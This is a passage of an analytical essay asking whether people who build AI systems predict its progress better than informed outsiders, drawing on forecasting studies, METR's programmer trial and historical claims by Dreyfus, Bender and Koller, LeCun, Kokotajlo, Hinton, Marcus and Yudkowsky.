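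An argument about what text lacks would at least be the right kind of support for a claim that training on text cannot teach a model to reason. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system cannot learn meaning from text alone. Measurements could also support the claim if performance on reasoning tasks stayed flat while loss kept falling, but critics would need to check a wide range of models first. Lourie and colleagues describe a reading test called BoolQ on which performance showed no trend with loss in one group of models, but a trend emerged in another group that covered a wider range of losses.

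Optimists often leave out a similar premise. They may say that loss falls predictably with more computing power, so enough computing power will produce human-level reasoning. This assumes that a model with low enough loss will reason at a human level, which scaling laws do not show.

### "Nobody understands these systems"

Amodei writes in an essay that "we have no idea", "at a specific or precise level", why an AI model makes the choices it does. In a footnote he compares AI models to snowflakes and economies, which people understand in principle but not in detail. The essay therefore doesn't support the claim, which some people make, that nobody understands anything about AI models.

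The training procedure and the loss are well understood, and theorists can also explain some of what happens during training. For example, in experiments that use all the training data at every step, sharpness, a measure of the curvature of the loss as the weights change, tends to rise until it is close to 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and then stay there. With a learning rate of 0.01, it settles near 200.

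Simple algebra shows why the threshold is 2/η. Suppose the loss is shaped like a bowl with sharpness *s*, and a weight is a distance *x* from the bottom. The slope is *s* × *x*, so after one step the distance is (1 − η*s*) × *x*. If η is 0.01, then 2/η is 200. When *s* is 150, the weight overshoots the bottom but ends up half as far away. When *s* is 300, it ends up twice as far away on the other side, and each further step doubles the distance again. Real losses have more complicated shapes, and *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* describes research on how those shapes push the sharpness back down. It also says that nobody has fully explained why sharpness rises in realistic networks.

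The claim that nobody understands these systems is therefore close to the truth about the detailed mechanism of a large model, but wrong about much else. It also doesn't justify saying that such a model might do anything at all. If the standard conjectures are right, a transformer that must answer in one pass cannot solve the cups problem for every length of list, whatever else remains unknown about it.

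### When an outsider's claim is justified

An outsider can make a justified claim about how well people understand AI without having built it. The following conditions are a synthesis of the evidence above, not an established test:

1. The claim makes clear whether it is about the procedure, regularities, the mechanism or limits.
2. It rests on public results that more than one group has obtained.
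3. Builders with opposed interests agree with it.
4. It has led to predictions that came true.

The claim that larger language models trained in the usual way will have a lower loss, by a roughly predictable amount, meets all of these conditions. It describes a regularity, several groups have published measurements of it, and researchers at rival companies found similar curves even though they disagreed about how to balance model size against the amount of training text. Chinchilla's results confirmed a prediction based on such curves. An economist or a journalist who has read this research can make the claim as confidently as an engineer.

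Agreement among builders does not by itself show that a method is well understood. Before the Chinchilla paper, rival companies were all training their largest models on too little text, partly because they had relied on the same earlier research. Agreement is better evidence when builders reach it independently, so an outsider should ask how they came to agree as well as whether they do.

A claim that a proof applies to real products needs a record of successful predictions, even though the proof itself does not. A critic who thinks the one-pass limit matters in practice could predict that models that must answer immediately will fail as the list of cup movements gets longer, and that models that can write out each step will do much better. Anyone with access to a model could test this in an afternoon.

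The running example does not meet these conditions. It treats knowing the procedure as knowing the limits, and it cites no public result that connects the two. Builders disagree about its conclusion, and it makes no prediction that anyone could check soon. A critic could defend a narrower claim, such as that researchers can't yet say in advance which abilities a larger model will have. That claim fits the published measurements and gives as much reason to doubt confident optimists as confident sceptics.

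## Whether builders predict better than others

If building AI teaches people what AI will do next, builders' predictions should come true more often than other people's. Several studies have compared predictions by people with relevant experience with what happened, including predictions about which research idea would work, how long a programming task would take and how quickly models would improve on tests. None of them tested people who had trained models and well-informed people who had not on the same AI questions, so each provides only partial evidence.

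### Choosing the better idea

AI researchers often have to choose which ideas to try, because each one takes time and computing power. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tests how well they choose, using pairs of competing methods from conference papers, such as two ways to trick a chatbot into ignoring its safety rules. The task was to read a description of both methods and say which had scored better on most of the paper's benchmarks (standard tests).

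The 25 researchers recruited worked in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with text. They had published an average of 18.6 papers each, and 68% had published on the topic they judged. Each of the 45 pairs went to five researchers, who spent about nine minutes on each judgement. They were experienced in AI research, but publishing in NLP doesn't necessarily mean having trained a large model.

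The majority of the five chose the better idea in 22 of the 45 pairs (48.9%), about the result expected by chance.

With only 45 pairs, chance can change this figure substantially. The standard error of a proportion is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the share of correct answers (here 0.489) and *n* is the number of pairs (45). This gives a standard error of about 7.5 percentage points and a 95% confidence interval from 34% to 63%. The experts could therefore have had some skill and been unlucky. A study would need nearly 200 pairs to have an 80% chance of telling a group that is right 60% of the time from one that is guessing.

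A majority vote should be more accurate than the individual voters if they have even a little skill and make different mistakes. If each expert had a 60% chance of being right, independently of the others, the majority of five would be right 68% of the time, which is above the interval. So either the individual experts were less than 60% accurate or they tended to make the same mistakes.

The experts did not agree with each other much. Each sided with the majority in 75% of cases, which Wen and colleagues compare to agreement among reviewers at a large AI conference. Five people tossing coins would side with their majority about 69% of the time, because each person's own vote counts towards the majority.

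To estimate the best that people could do, Wen and colleagues also took the most accurate expert on each of the five topics. Together these experts got 27 of the 45 pairs right, or 60%. But Wen and colleagues picked them by their scores on the same pairs, which favours anyone who was lucky. With nine pairs per topic, the best of five people tossing coins would get about 69% right on average, so the 60% is not evidence that some of the experts had real skill.

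Mathematics seems to have caused some of the mistakes. On pairs where the more mathematical idea performed worse, the experts often chose it anyway.

Wen and colleagues did not test any non-builders, so their study can't show whether experience helps. Any benefit in this sample was limited, though, because the experts were right about half the time, as someone who knew nothing about AI could have been by guessing. Experienced researchers may be good at recognising ideas that will fail completely, but the task didn't test this because both ideas in each pair had reached a published paper.

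### A model that learned from results

Wen and colleagues also trained a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and their outcomes, and connected it to a program that finds and summarises related papers. This system chose the better idea in 29 of the 45 pairs, or 64.4%. At least one idea in each test pair had appeared after the model's training data ended, and the program searched only papers from before that date, so the system could not look up the answers.

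The system beat the experts' majority by seven pairs. Whether luck could explain this depends on how many pairs only one side got right. If there were 21, the system would have won them 14 to 7, and a fair coin produces a split at least that uneven about 19% of the time. If there were only seven, all won by the system, the chance would be under 2%. Better evidence that the system has some skill comes from the full set of 1,585 pairs, which the experts did not attempt. The system got 77% of them right, with a standard error of only about one percentage point.

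Without the special training, the same model got about 52% with the same access to papers, and other leading models of the time did no better or only slightly better. Most of the improvement came from training on thousands of results. In a test on 600 pairs before the special training, GPT-4.1 scored 38.8% with summaries based on papers' abstracts, which made it favour older ideas, and 53.0% with summaries of the whole papers.

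The system had never run an experiment, but it had learned from far more results than most researchers see in a career. Each had a clear answer, which is the kind of feedback that Kahneman and Klein say people need to develop reliable intuition. This weakens the claim that only people who do the work can learn to predict its results. It doesn't show that a journalist could learn the same thing by reading, because no person could study 6,000 pairs so closely.

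A follow-up suggests that the model doesn't have to be large. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, collected 11,488 pairs of ideas from public rankings of AI methods and trained models with only 8 billion weights. Their best model chose the better idea 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5 without special training. On Wen and colleagues' pairs, another of the small models scored 67.5%, below the 77% that GPT-4.1 scored after special training. That is a better comparison than the one Mule and colleagues make, with the 51.4% GPT-4.1 scored before it.

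Both teams showed the models each pair twice, with the ideas in opposite orders, and counted an answer as correct only if the model chose the better idea both times. A model that guesses at random each time would score 25% rather than 50%, so the models' scores aren't directly comparable with people's. For most of their data, Mule and colleagues drew the training and test ideas from the same years, while Wen and colleagues kept the newest ideas for the test, which is closer to real forecasting.

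The small models did much worse outside language processing. On pairs from areas such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules, the best of them scored 49% and GPT-5 scored 46%. Some of the small models' explanations were also poor. One model came to justify its choices on the grounds that an idea was more recent, even when the descriptions had no dates. A forecaster can therefore have a good record and still give bad reasons, so a listener should give more weight to the record, when there is one, than to the explanation.

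Mule and colleagues included no human comparison in their main results, so the 25 researchers are the only people whose accuracy at this task is known from these two studies.

### What carrying out an idea adds

Someone who tries an idea learns things that a person who only reads about it cannot. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) measured how much this changes expert opinion.

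Si and colleagues recruited 43 researchers and gave each a research idea in language processing to carry out. An AI system had written 24 of the ideas and human researchers the other 19. Participants chose their preferred topics, but Si and colleagues assigned the ideas within those topics at random and did not reveal who had written them. Each participant then spent about 100 hours running experiments and writing a short paper.

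Experts had rated the written ideas in an earlier study. Another 58 experts from a similar pool then rated the finished projects without knowing where the ideas came from. Both groups used a scale from 1 to 10.

| Rating | Written idea | Finished project | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness, AI-written ideas | 6.00 | 4.13 | −1.88 |
| Effectiveness, human ideas | 4.83 | 4.78 | −0.05 |
| Overall quality, AI-written ideas | 5.38 | 3.41 | −1.98 |
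| Overall quality, human ideas | 4.60 | 3.97 | −0.63 |

When the experts judged the written ideas, they expected the AI-written ones to be more effective. After the experiments, they rated the AI-written ideas below the human ones. The final difference is not statistically significant if each idea counts once, because there were only 43 ideas, but ratings clearly fell more for the AI-written ideas than for the human ones. For most measures, the rating of a written idea was only weakly related to the rating of the finished project.

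The reviewers' comments help explain the fall. When they had only a description, many assumed the method would work and asked how interesting it would be if it did. One admitted, "This is pretty hard to predict." Once they could see the experiments, they noticed that a method barely improved on a simple alternative, used too much computing power or needed a fairer comparison. Some of the fall probably came from stricter reviewing, but the human ideas were reviewed just as strictly and their effectiveness rating hardly changed.

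Changes during the projects do not explain much of it either. For six of the AI-written ideas, the researchers replaced a planned human evaluation with an automatic one to save time and money. When Si and colleagues excluded those six, the AI-written ideas still lost significantly more.

The people whose ratings changed the findings had not carried out the projects. They had read a paper and looked at the code, spending less than an hour on average on each review. The experts who rated the written ideas were just as qualified but had no results to look at. The study therefore measures the value of having results rather than the value of building, and anyone who can understand a published result can benefit from having results.

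Builders often see results first because they have access to them. To measure what builders learn from the work itself, Si and colleagues would have had to ask the 43 researchers to predict how a related idea would turn out, and compare their predictions with those of people who had only read the finished papers.

All the ideas were about new ways to prompt existing models, and none of the projects involved training a large one, so the findings might not apply to more ambitious research. Still, a claim that AI needs a particular missing ingredient is also an untested idea, and usually a much vaguer one. If experts misjudge detailed plans for three-month projects, there is little reason to expect anyone to accurately predict the effect of an untried ingredient.

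### Predictions about one's own work

In 2025 METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, tested how well experienced programmers judge AI in their own work. The 16 programmers worked on 246 tasks from open-source software projects they already knew well. For each task, METR decided at random whether the programmer could use AI tools.

Before they started, the programmers predicted that AI would cut the time they needed by 24%, but it increased the time by 19%. METR also asked economists and machine-learning experts, who predicted cuts of 39% and 38% respectively.

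| | Time with AI for a task that takes 100 minutes without it |
|---|---|
| Economists' prediction | 61 minutes |
| Machine-learning experts' prediction | 62 minutes |
| Programmers' own prediction | 76 minutes |
| Measured result | 119 minutes |

The two groups of outside experts allow a rare comparison between people who know machine learning and people who know another field. Their average predictions were only one percentage point apart, and both were badly wrong. Knowing how models work did not seem to help people predict how useful the models would be to someone else. The programmers' own predictions were closer, perhaps because they knew the work, but they also expected AI to help, and it slowed them down.

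After doing the tasks, the programmers still wrongly believed that AI had saved them about 20% of their time. They did each of their tasks only once, either with AI or without it, so they never saw how long it would have taken the other way. Even people who use a tool every day can lack the feedback they need to judge it.

Most programmers who work with AI tools have never trained a model, so the trial tests what people learn about AI from using it. Its result is a reason to be cautious about unmeasured claims that a tool has doubled someone's output, and about what employees of AI companies say about how much their own models help them.

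The 19% figure is now old, and it came from programmers using early-2025 tools on unusually large projects they knew well. METR tried to repeat the measurement with newer tools, but said in February 2026 that the new data were unreliable. Many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, so some declined to take part and others held back tasks they did not want to do unaided. The missing tasks were probably ones where AI helps most, which would make the tools look less useful than they are. METR thought AI was probably speeding programmers up more than it had a year earlier, but could not say by how much.

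That problem affects estimates of what AI does for programmers today, but not the comparison between the 2025 predictions and the 2025 result, since both came from the original trial.

### Forecasts of AI progress

Predictions about what models will be able to do are closer to the claims people argue about in public. In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, began a series of contests in which he paid professional forecasters to predict the best scores AI systems would reach on several benchmarks. On MATH, a set of competition problems for school students, they expected a best score of about 13% by June 2022, but the best model scored about 50%.

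Steinhardt recorded his own forecasts for the round that ended in June 2023 and compared them with those of several groups. By his account, the crowd on the public forecasting site Metaculus did best, followed closely by him, then AI experts, then superforecasters. This gives some support to both sides. The AI experts beat the superforecasters, who are generalists, but a crowd that anyone could join did as well as an experienced researcher who had helped create the benchmarks. The comparison used very few questions, so the order could easily have been different in another year.

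A much larger contest, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, took place in 2022. It brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on threats such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They forecast 172 questions, discussed them in teams and tried to change each other's minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament* covers the first 38 questions with known answers. Four of these are about AI benchmarks, and others cover different measures of AI progress. The table gives the average probability that each group assigned to the actual outcomes of the four benchmark questions.

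| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, an exam in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test with long passages | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts did better on all four, and gave the actual outcomes about two and a half times as much probability on average. But both groups were surprised. Even the experts gave a gold-medal result by 2025 less than a one in eleven chance.

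The four questions also provide less evidence than four independent questions would, because the same surprise affected all four answers. Language models improved faster than most people expected, so anyone who was generally optimistic about AI would have predicted better than anyone who was generally doubtful, even if neither knew much about how models work.

The climate questions suggest that optimism could be part of the explanation. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and domain experts expected $3.50. It cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air a year, and domain experts expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Experts in both AI and climate technology expected faster progress in their field than superforecasters did, which made them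 more accurate about the AI benchmarks and less accurate about climate technology.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and domain experts who answered within their own fields were almost equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. However, individual forecasters in the tournament did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Those rules had an advantage because many of the questions were about rare events that did not occur or quantities that change slowly. The median forecast of the whole group was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still did not clearly beat the trend rule.

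### Whether the tournament's AI experts had built AI

The experts' advantage on the AI benchmarks would be evidence that builders predict better only if the experts were builders. The Forecasting Research Institute's accuracy figures cover domain experts as one group and do not show how many had trained an AI system.

One participant's account suggests that few of the tournament's experts may have built AI systems. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, a 2023 blog post, quotes the superforecaster Peter McCluskey, who wrote, "I didn't notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning." He thought the organisers had chosen experts mainly for having a respectable publication on one of the risks, and he felt he knew as much about the risks of AI as any of the experts he dealt with. But the organisers had divided participants into teams, so he met only a small fraction of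 the 169, and the builders could have been on other teams.

If McCluskey's impression is right, the experts' better results on the benchmarks are evidence that informed outsiders can predict AI progress well. People who had studied the risks of AI, but had probably not trained models, thought rapid progress was more likely than did generalists with excellent forecasting records in other subjects. According to McCluskey, many superforecasters suspected that recent progress was the same kind of hype that had led to earlier disappointments. Someone who knew the field mostly from the news could reasonably have thought so in 2022, but someone who had followed the research was more likely to see why the recent progress might not end in disappointment again.

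McCluskey had little success in changing their minds. The main exception was a forecaster who thought it was a great mystery how an AI could ever understand causality. After McCluskey pointed him to Judea Pearl's work, he began to think the problem might be solvable. The forecaster had believed a requirement claim without knowing the relevant research, and he needed only a reference from someone who knew it, so neither of them had to build anything.

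Astral Codex Ten also gives some reason to doubt that superforecasters ignored the technology. It quotes the tournament's report, which found little or no difference between the groups in their forecasts of 2030 scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY. The groups disagreed much more about what high scores would mean and whether a model that did well on tests would have more general intelligence.

### From short forecasts to long ones

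The institute found that the correlations between forecasters' accuracy on the first 38 questions and their beliefs about the long-term risks were close to zero. The most accurate forecasters were about as worried about AI as the least accurate. A good record over two or three years is therefore little reason to prefer one person's view of 2100 to another's, though it may still help in judging predictions about the next few years.

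Some longer forecasts from 2022 can be checked in 2030. For example, superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and domain experts a 9% chance, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The experts will deserve more credit if he does, though both groups considered it very unlikely. If he doesn't, the result will be only weak evidence about which group predicts better, because both expected it.

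In more recent forecasts, superforecasters no longer appear more doubtful than experts. The institute now runs a regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In spring 2026, the institute asked the panel when most of its members would agree that artificial general intelligence exists, defined as AI that outperforms nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Among those who assumed this would happen before 2100, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. This survey and the earlier one used different questions, so the change is hard to measure.

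These figures do not separate panel members who have trained models from those who have not. They are also only opinions for now, and the groups could agree and still be wrong. The institute said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

### Where experience has helped, and the missing comparison

Experience clearly helps people make complicated things work, such as lasers or training runs, but there is much less evidence that it helps them predict. The best evidence comes from short-term forecasts of benchmark scores, where AI experts did better than superforecasters in both Steinhardt's 2023 round and the 2022 tournament. But they may have done better because they had read the research or were optimistic, and nobody has shown that experience building AI systems was the reason. In a study by Wen and colleagues, experienced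 researchers did no better than chance at choosing between two ideas in their own specialities. In METR's trial, machine-learning experts were as wrong as economists about how much AI would help programmers.

The superforecasters were among the best generalist forecasters available, yet their 2022 forecasts for the AI benchmarks were less accurate than the domain experts'. People who write confident columns about AI usually have no measured forecasting record, so there is even less reason to rely on their predictions.

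A direct test would ask at least three groups to make predictions about the same questions in AI development: people who have trained language models, people who follow the research closely and talk to researchers but have never trained a model, and people who know AI from the news. If the first group predicted better than the second, building would have taught them something that study does not. If the first two did equally well and both did better than the third, knowledge of the field would matter more than experience building systems.

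Part of this experiment would take little work because the questions already exist. To tell a group that is right 60% of the time from one that is right 50% of the time, researchers would need about 390 independent judgements from each. Wen and colleagues have 1,585 checked pairs, and their experts took about nine minutes per judgement, so each group would need about 60 hours. More judgements would be better because one person's answers are not fully independent, and new pairs would be safer than ones participants may have read about.

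The other part would take longer, because everyone would give probabilities for what AI systems will be able to do in one, two and five years. The questions should include both abilities that sceptics expect models to lack and abilities that optimists expect them to gain, so that nobody can score well just by being hopeful or doubtful. Builders with access to unreleased models should form a separate group, because otherwise an advantage from seeing secret results would look like an advantage from knowing how to train a model.

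## How past claims about what AI requires turned out

Nobody has run that experiment, but people have been making claims about what AI requires for more than sixty years, and some are old enough to check. To judge a claim fairly, we need to know what the person said, what they had built by then, what they thought AI needed, and what later systems did.

### Dreyfus and the digital computer

In the early 1960s the RAND Corporation, a research organisation in California, wanted an outside opinion on its AI programme, led by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon. It chose the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, whose brother worked there as a computer specialist (Brey 2001). Dreyfus had not built an AI system.

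Most AI programs in 1965 followed rules that people had written. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) argued that people do three things such programs cannot. People notice what matters at the edge of their attention without checking every item, separate the essential parts of a problem from the incidental ones, and leave an ambiguity unresolved until they have to settle it. He expected digital computers to handle simple formal tasks such as logic and checkers, make little progress in chess, and fail to understand ordinary language. He wrote that significant progress on chess and language "must await computers of an entirely different sort", and the only example he could name was the human brain. He later argued that a machine would need a body.

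Dreyfus's argument about chess shows how he reached this conclusion. A chess program has to judge whether a piece is in danger. That depends on whether another piece defends it, who is attacking and whether a forced checkmate is possible, and some of those factors depend on which pieces are in danger. Dreyfus thought a programmer who tried to define "danger" fully would end up with a circular definition, while one who stopped early would have a program that played crudely. Human players avoid this problem by making the idea only as precise as the next move requires.

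Dreyfus also had good evidence that builders were too confident. In 1957 Simon had predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. Three years later a ten-year-old novice beat the chess program Simon had written with Newell and J. C. Shaw. In 1965 Dreyfus could still write that "no chess program can play even amateur chess".

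Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, wrote an angry reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). In it he describes arranging for Dreyfus to play a chess program by Richard Greenblatt, also at MIT. The program won easily. A computing newsletter printed the game alongside only Dreyfus's sentence about amateur chess. Dreyfus protested that he had been stating a fact about existing programs, not making a prediction.

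That is a fair reading, but Dreyfus had also written that "the boundary is near". Papert asked whether Greenblatt's program counted as a significant development. If it did, Dreyfus's way of locating the boundary had failed. If it didn't, a digital computer could play good tournament chess without any significant development, so the boundary was beyond the level most human players reach.

Papert objected more broadly that Dreyfus treated the failure of particular programs as evidence about every possible program, and ignored the size of the computer. A chess position offers roughly 30 legal moves and a checkers position roughly 7, so looking six moves ahead means considering 30⁶ (729 million) sequences in chess and 7⁶ (117,649) in checkers. Chess takes about 6,000 times more work at that depth, a difference that faster machines and better programs can reduce. In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, a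 digital computer that searched enormous numbers of positions, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. This fulfilled Simon's chess prediction 30 years late, using the kind of machine that Dreyfus had said would not be enough.

Dreyfus's claims about language held up better. Rule-based translation had disappointed its supporters, and the systems that eventually translated well learned from examples. He had quoted the mathematician Claude Shannon, who imagined a computer that worked with "patterns, concepts, and vague similarities", and neural networks fit that description fairly well. But they run on digital computers, so although Dreyfus was right that the rule-based programs were weak, he was wrong about what would replace them.

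Papert was more convincing about Dreyfus's reasoning than about the state of the field. He said he was not debating Dreyfus's conclusions, and he had little to say about translation. He also wrote that one could more easily accuse Simon of underestimating AI's potential than of boasting. Yet in 1965, in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*, Simon had predicted that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work" a man can do, and by 1985 no machine could do more than a small part of that work. Simon had helped write some of the best AI programs in existence, and in 1958 he and his colleagues had claimed that "only moderate extrapolation is required" from such programs to reach the problem-solving power that his earlier forecasts needed.

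### Meaning from text alone

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on form "has a priori no way to learn meaning". They had experience with other kinds of language technology, but they tested GPT-2, a large language model, through a public demonstration page. According to the essay *To Dissect an Octopus*, their paper won an award at a leading conference on language processing.

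"Climbing towards NLU" defines form as the marks or sounds of a language, and meaning as a relation between expressions and what people intend to communicate with them. It represents this relation as a set of pairs (*e*, *i*), where *e* is an expression and *i* is an intent. A text-only model's training data includes many examples of *e* but none of *i*. The paper argues that more text doesn't help, because the intents are missing from all of it.

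Bender and Koller illustrate this with an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands. It listens to two people exchange messages in English and becomes very good at predicting the replies. When it cuts the cable and pretends to be one of the two people, it manages small talk. Then the other person writes that a bear is chasing her and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. The octopus has never connected the words to bears or sticks, so Bender and Koller say it cannot help.

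The thesis about meaning is separate from the tasks they expected such a system to fail, and the tasks are easier to check.

| Task | What Bender and Koller expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Complete "Three plus five equals" | Beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, "any pure LM" (language model) | In May 2020 OpenAI reported that GPT-3 got every two-digit addition problem in its test right |
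| Advise someone fighting a bear with sticks | The octopus would fail, and GPT-2's answers were useless | Today's chatbots give sensible advice, but their training goes beyond predicting text |
| Run a Java program after seeing only Java code | Impossible | No clean test, because public code includes examples of inputs and outputs |
| Answer questions about photos after seeing text and photos that nobody had matched | Impossible | Not really tested, because developers train models on matched images and text |

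Bender and Koller's claim about arithmetic failed before the conference took place. GPT-3 could do simple arithmetic after being trained only to predict text, although OpenAI put some worked examples in front of each question. The version of GPT-2 that Bender and Koller tried had 774 million weights, and GPT-3 had 175 billion, about 226 times as many. They had mistaken a limit of one small model for a limit of the method, as Papert had accused Dreyfus of doing.

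Someone can accept this result and still hold the thesis about meaning by saying that GPT-3 produced correct sums without understanding numbers. Bender and Koller anticipated a similar case in translation. They wrote that it would seem to contradict their conclusion if models trained without paired translations became as accurate as models trained with them. But they then suggested that accurate translation might not require understanding.

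A defender who replies that every task a model performs can be done without meaning can't be proven wrong, but the thesis then no longer predicts what a model will be unable to do. It may still be a good account of meaning, but it can't serve as the missing premise in the claim that next-word prediction will never lead to human-level reasoning.

The argument in Bender and Koller's 2020 paper covers fewer systems than people often assume. They limit it to models trained only to predict text, and they accept that training on photographs, or on text that people have labelled, could teach some aspects of meaning. Developers train today's chatbots on human ratings, and many on images too. A critic who quotes the paper against such a chatbot needs to show that the argument still applies to it.

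### What LeCun thought text could never teach

Yann LeCun had far more experience building AI systems than Dreyfus or Bender and Koller, having developed neural networks for decades. A January 2022 Lex Fridman Podcast interview, *Yann LeCun*, introduces him as Meta's chief AI scientist and a winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. He was also working on a different approach, in which machines learn about the world by watching it, as babies do.

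In that interview, LeCun gave an unusually specific example. If you put an object on a table and push the table, the object moves with it. He thought no text explained this, so a model trained on text would never learn it, not even a "GPT-5000".

By 2023 chatbots could answer LeCun's question about the table and many variations on it, such as a vase on a trolley or a cat on a moving rug. GPT-3.5, which worked only with text, could usually answer. GPT-4 could too, but it had also trained on images, so its answers are not a perfect test of what text can teach. LeCun's example may have entered the training data after he gave it in public, which could explain correct answers about the table but not about the variations.

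LeCun seems to have assumed that a model can learn a fact from text only if some text states it. But novels and accident reports describe trays that tip, cups that slide and luggage that travels with a train, and a model can learn the general pattern from them. People also learn a lot about unfamiliar places from books that never state the basic facts.

Two years later, LeCun made a more careful argument in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun* (March 2024), where he compared how much data children and language models receive. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerve carries 20 million bytes a second, the child has received about 10¹⁵ bytes, roughly 50 times the 2 × 10¹³ bytes of text used to train a large model. But this comparison measures only quantity, and much of what a child sees repeats from one second to the next, so a page of text may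 contain more new information than an hour of looking at a wall.

Other examples from the same interview have held up better. *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun* quotes him as saying that language models can pass the bar exam but can't learn to drive in 20 hours, as a 17-year-old can, or learn to clear a dinner table in one go, as a 10-year-old can. No language model has learned either skill that quickly. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several cities, but their developers needed far more than 20 hours of driving data and did not rely on text alone.

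His wider view, which he still holds in 2026, may be right even though his most precise example failed within about a year. His experience did not prevent that mistake, but it may have helped him choose the driving example, which concerns how quickly a system learns, a subject that people who train models know well.

### An outsider's forecast

Daniel Kokotajlo had a background in philosophy and studied the future of AI, but he had not trained language models when he wrote "What 2026 Looks Like" in August 2021. In this year-by-year story of 2022 to 2026, developers built larger models, trained them further for particular jobs, and linked several copies together to divide up the work. The story implied that AI could become widely useful without a completely new method. He later worked on governance at OpenAI and resigned in April 2024, according to *AI 2027 vs. Reality*.

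The author of *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) picked out 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024 and graded them.

| Year | Right | Ambiguous or partly right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 |

Kokotajlo was fully right on 54% of the predictions. His accuracy fell from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024, as one would expect for forecasts further ahead. The grader thought his technical predictions were generally more accurate than those about society. One of the best was that the largest training run of 2024 would use about 5 × 10²⁵ calculations, and a reader pointed to a model from that year that used about 3 × 10²⁵. Two of the worst were that enthusiasm for chatbots would begin to fade in 2024 and that many new factories would ease the chip shortage.

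This is a good record for an essay written more than a year before ChatGPT, but the grading is rough. The grader spent about an hour on it and relied mostly on intuition, with an occasional web search. Some predictions, such as "The hype is building", were very vague. The grader also changed several scores after talking to Eli Lifland, who has since written forecasts with Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo had presented the essay as one possible future rather than a list of predictions.

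Kokotajlo also underestimated at least one method. In his forecast for 2024, systems that wrote notes to themselves as they worked did much worse than people had hoped and often drifted into gibberish. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model it had trained to write out long chains of reasoning before answering. The model did much better than earlier ones on hard math and programming problems. The grader judged Kokotajlo's predictions too pessimistic, on the whole, about what AI would be able to do.

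His team at the AI Futures Project has since graded its own later scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. The team reports that computing power grew mostly on pace, with the possible exception of the largest training run. It estimated that no company had done a training run substantially larger than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, but it was very unsure because companies keep these figures secret.

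### Radiologists and the wall

Geoffrey Hinton, one of the main developers of modern neural networks, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it was obvious that deep learning would outperform them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. He believed the method already existed and needed only time and data.

By 2021 AI could match specialists at finding certain problems on certain scans, but it had not replaced them, and hospitals are still training radiologists in 2026. Hinton told The New York Times in 2025 that he had been thinking only of image analysis and had got the timing wrong. He was an expert on whether neural networks could learn to read images, but whether hospitals still need radiologists also depends on what else radiologists do, who is legally responsible for a missed tumour, and how hospitals buy software.

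In March 2022, the psychologist Gary Marcus published an essay, "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". He had co-founded a machine-learning company, which Uber bought in 2016, but he had not trained a large language model. He argued that AI would need to combine neural networks with symbol manipulation, which is explicit operations on symbols, as in algebra or a computer program.

The title of Gary Marcus's March 2022 essay, "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", was wrong as a description of the near future. ChatGPT appeared eight months later and GPT-4 followed in March 2023, both based on deep learning and much more capable than earlier chatbots. Marcus's claim that deep learning needed to be combined with symbol manipulation is harder to judge. Many current systems write and run computer programs, which manipulate symbols, while solving problems. Marcus can call that the combination he asked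 for, while his opponents can say that a neural network learned to use a tool.

### An audit of Yudkowsky's predictions

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote "Artificial Addition", is known for saying that advanced AI will almost certainly kill everyone. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel (2022) collected his earlier predictions to see whether his confidence deserves special weight.

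Some of these claims were plainly wrong. In 1999, aged about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology powerful enough to destroy the planet would arrive by 2010. In 2001 he expected his small team to build an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. He was trying to build AI at the time, and his institute was designing a new programming language for it, but this work was nothing like training a language model.

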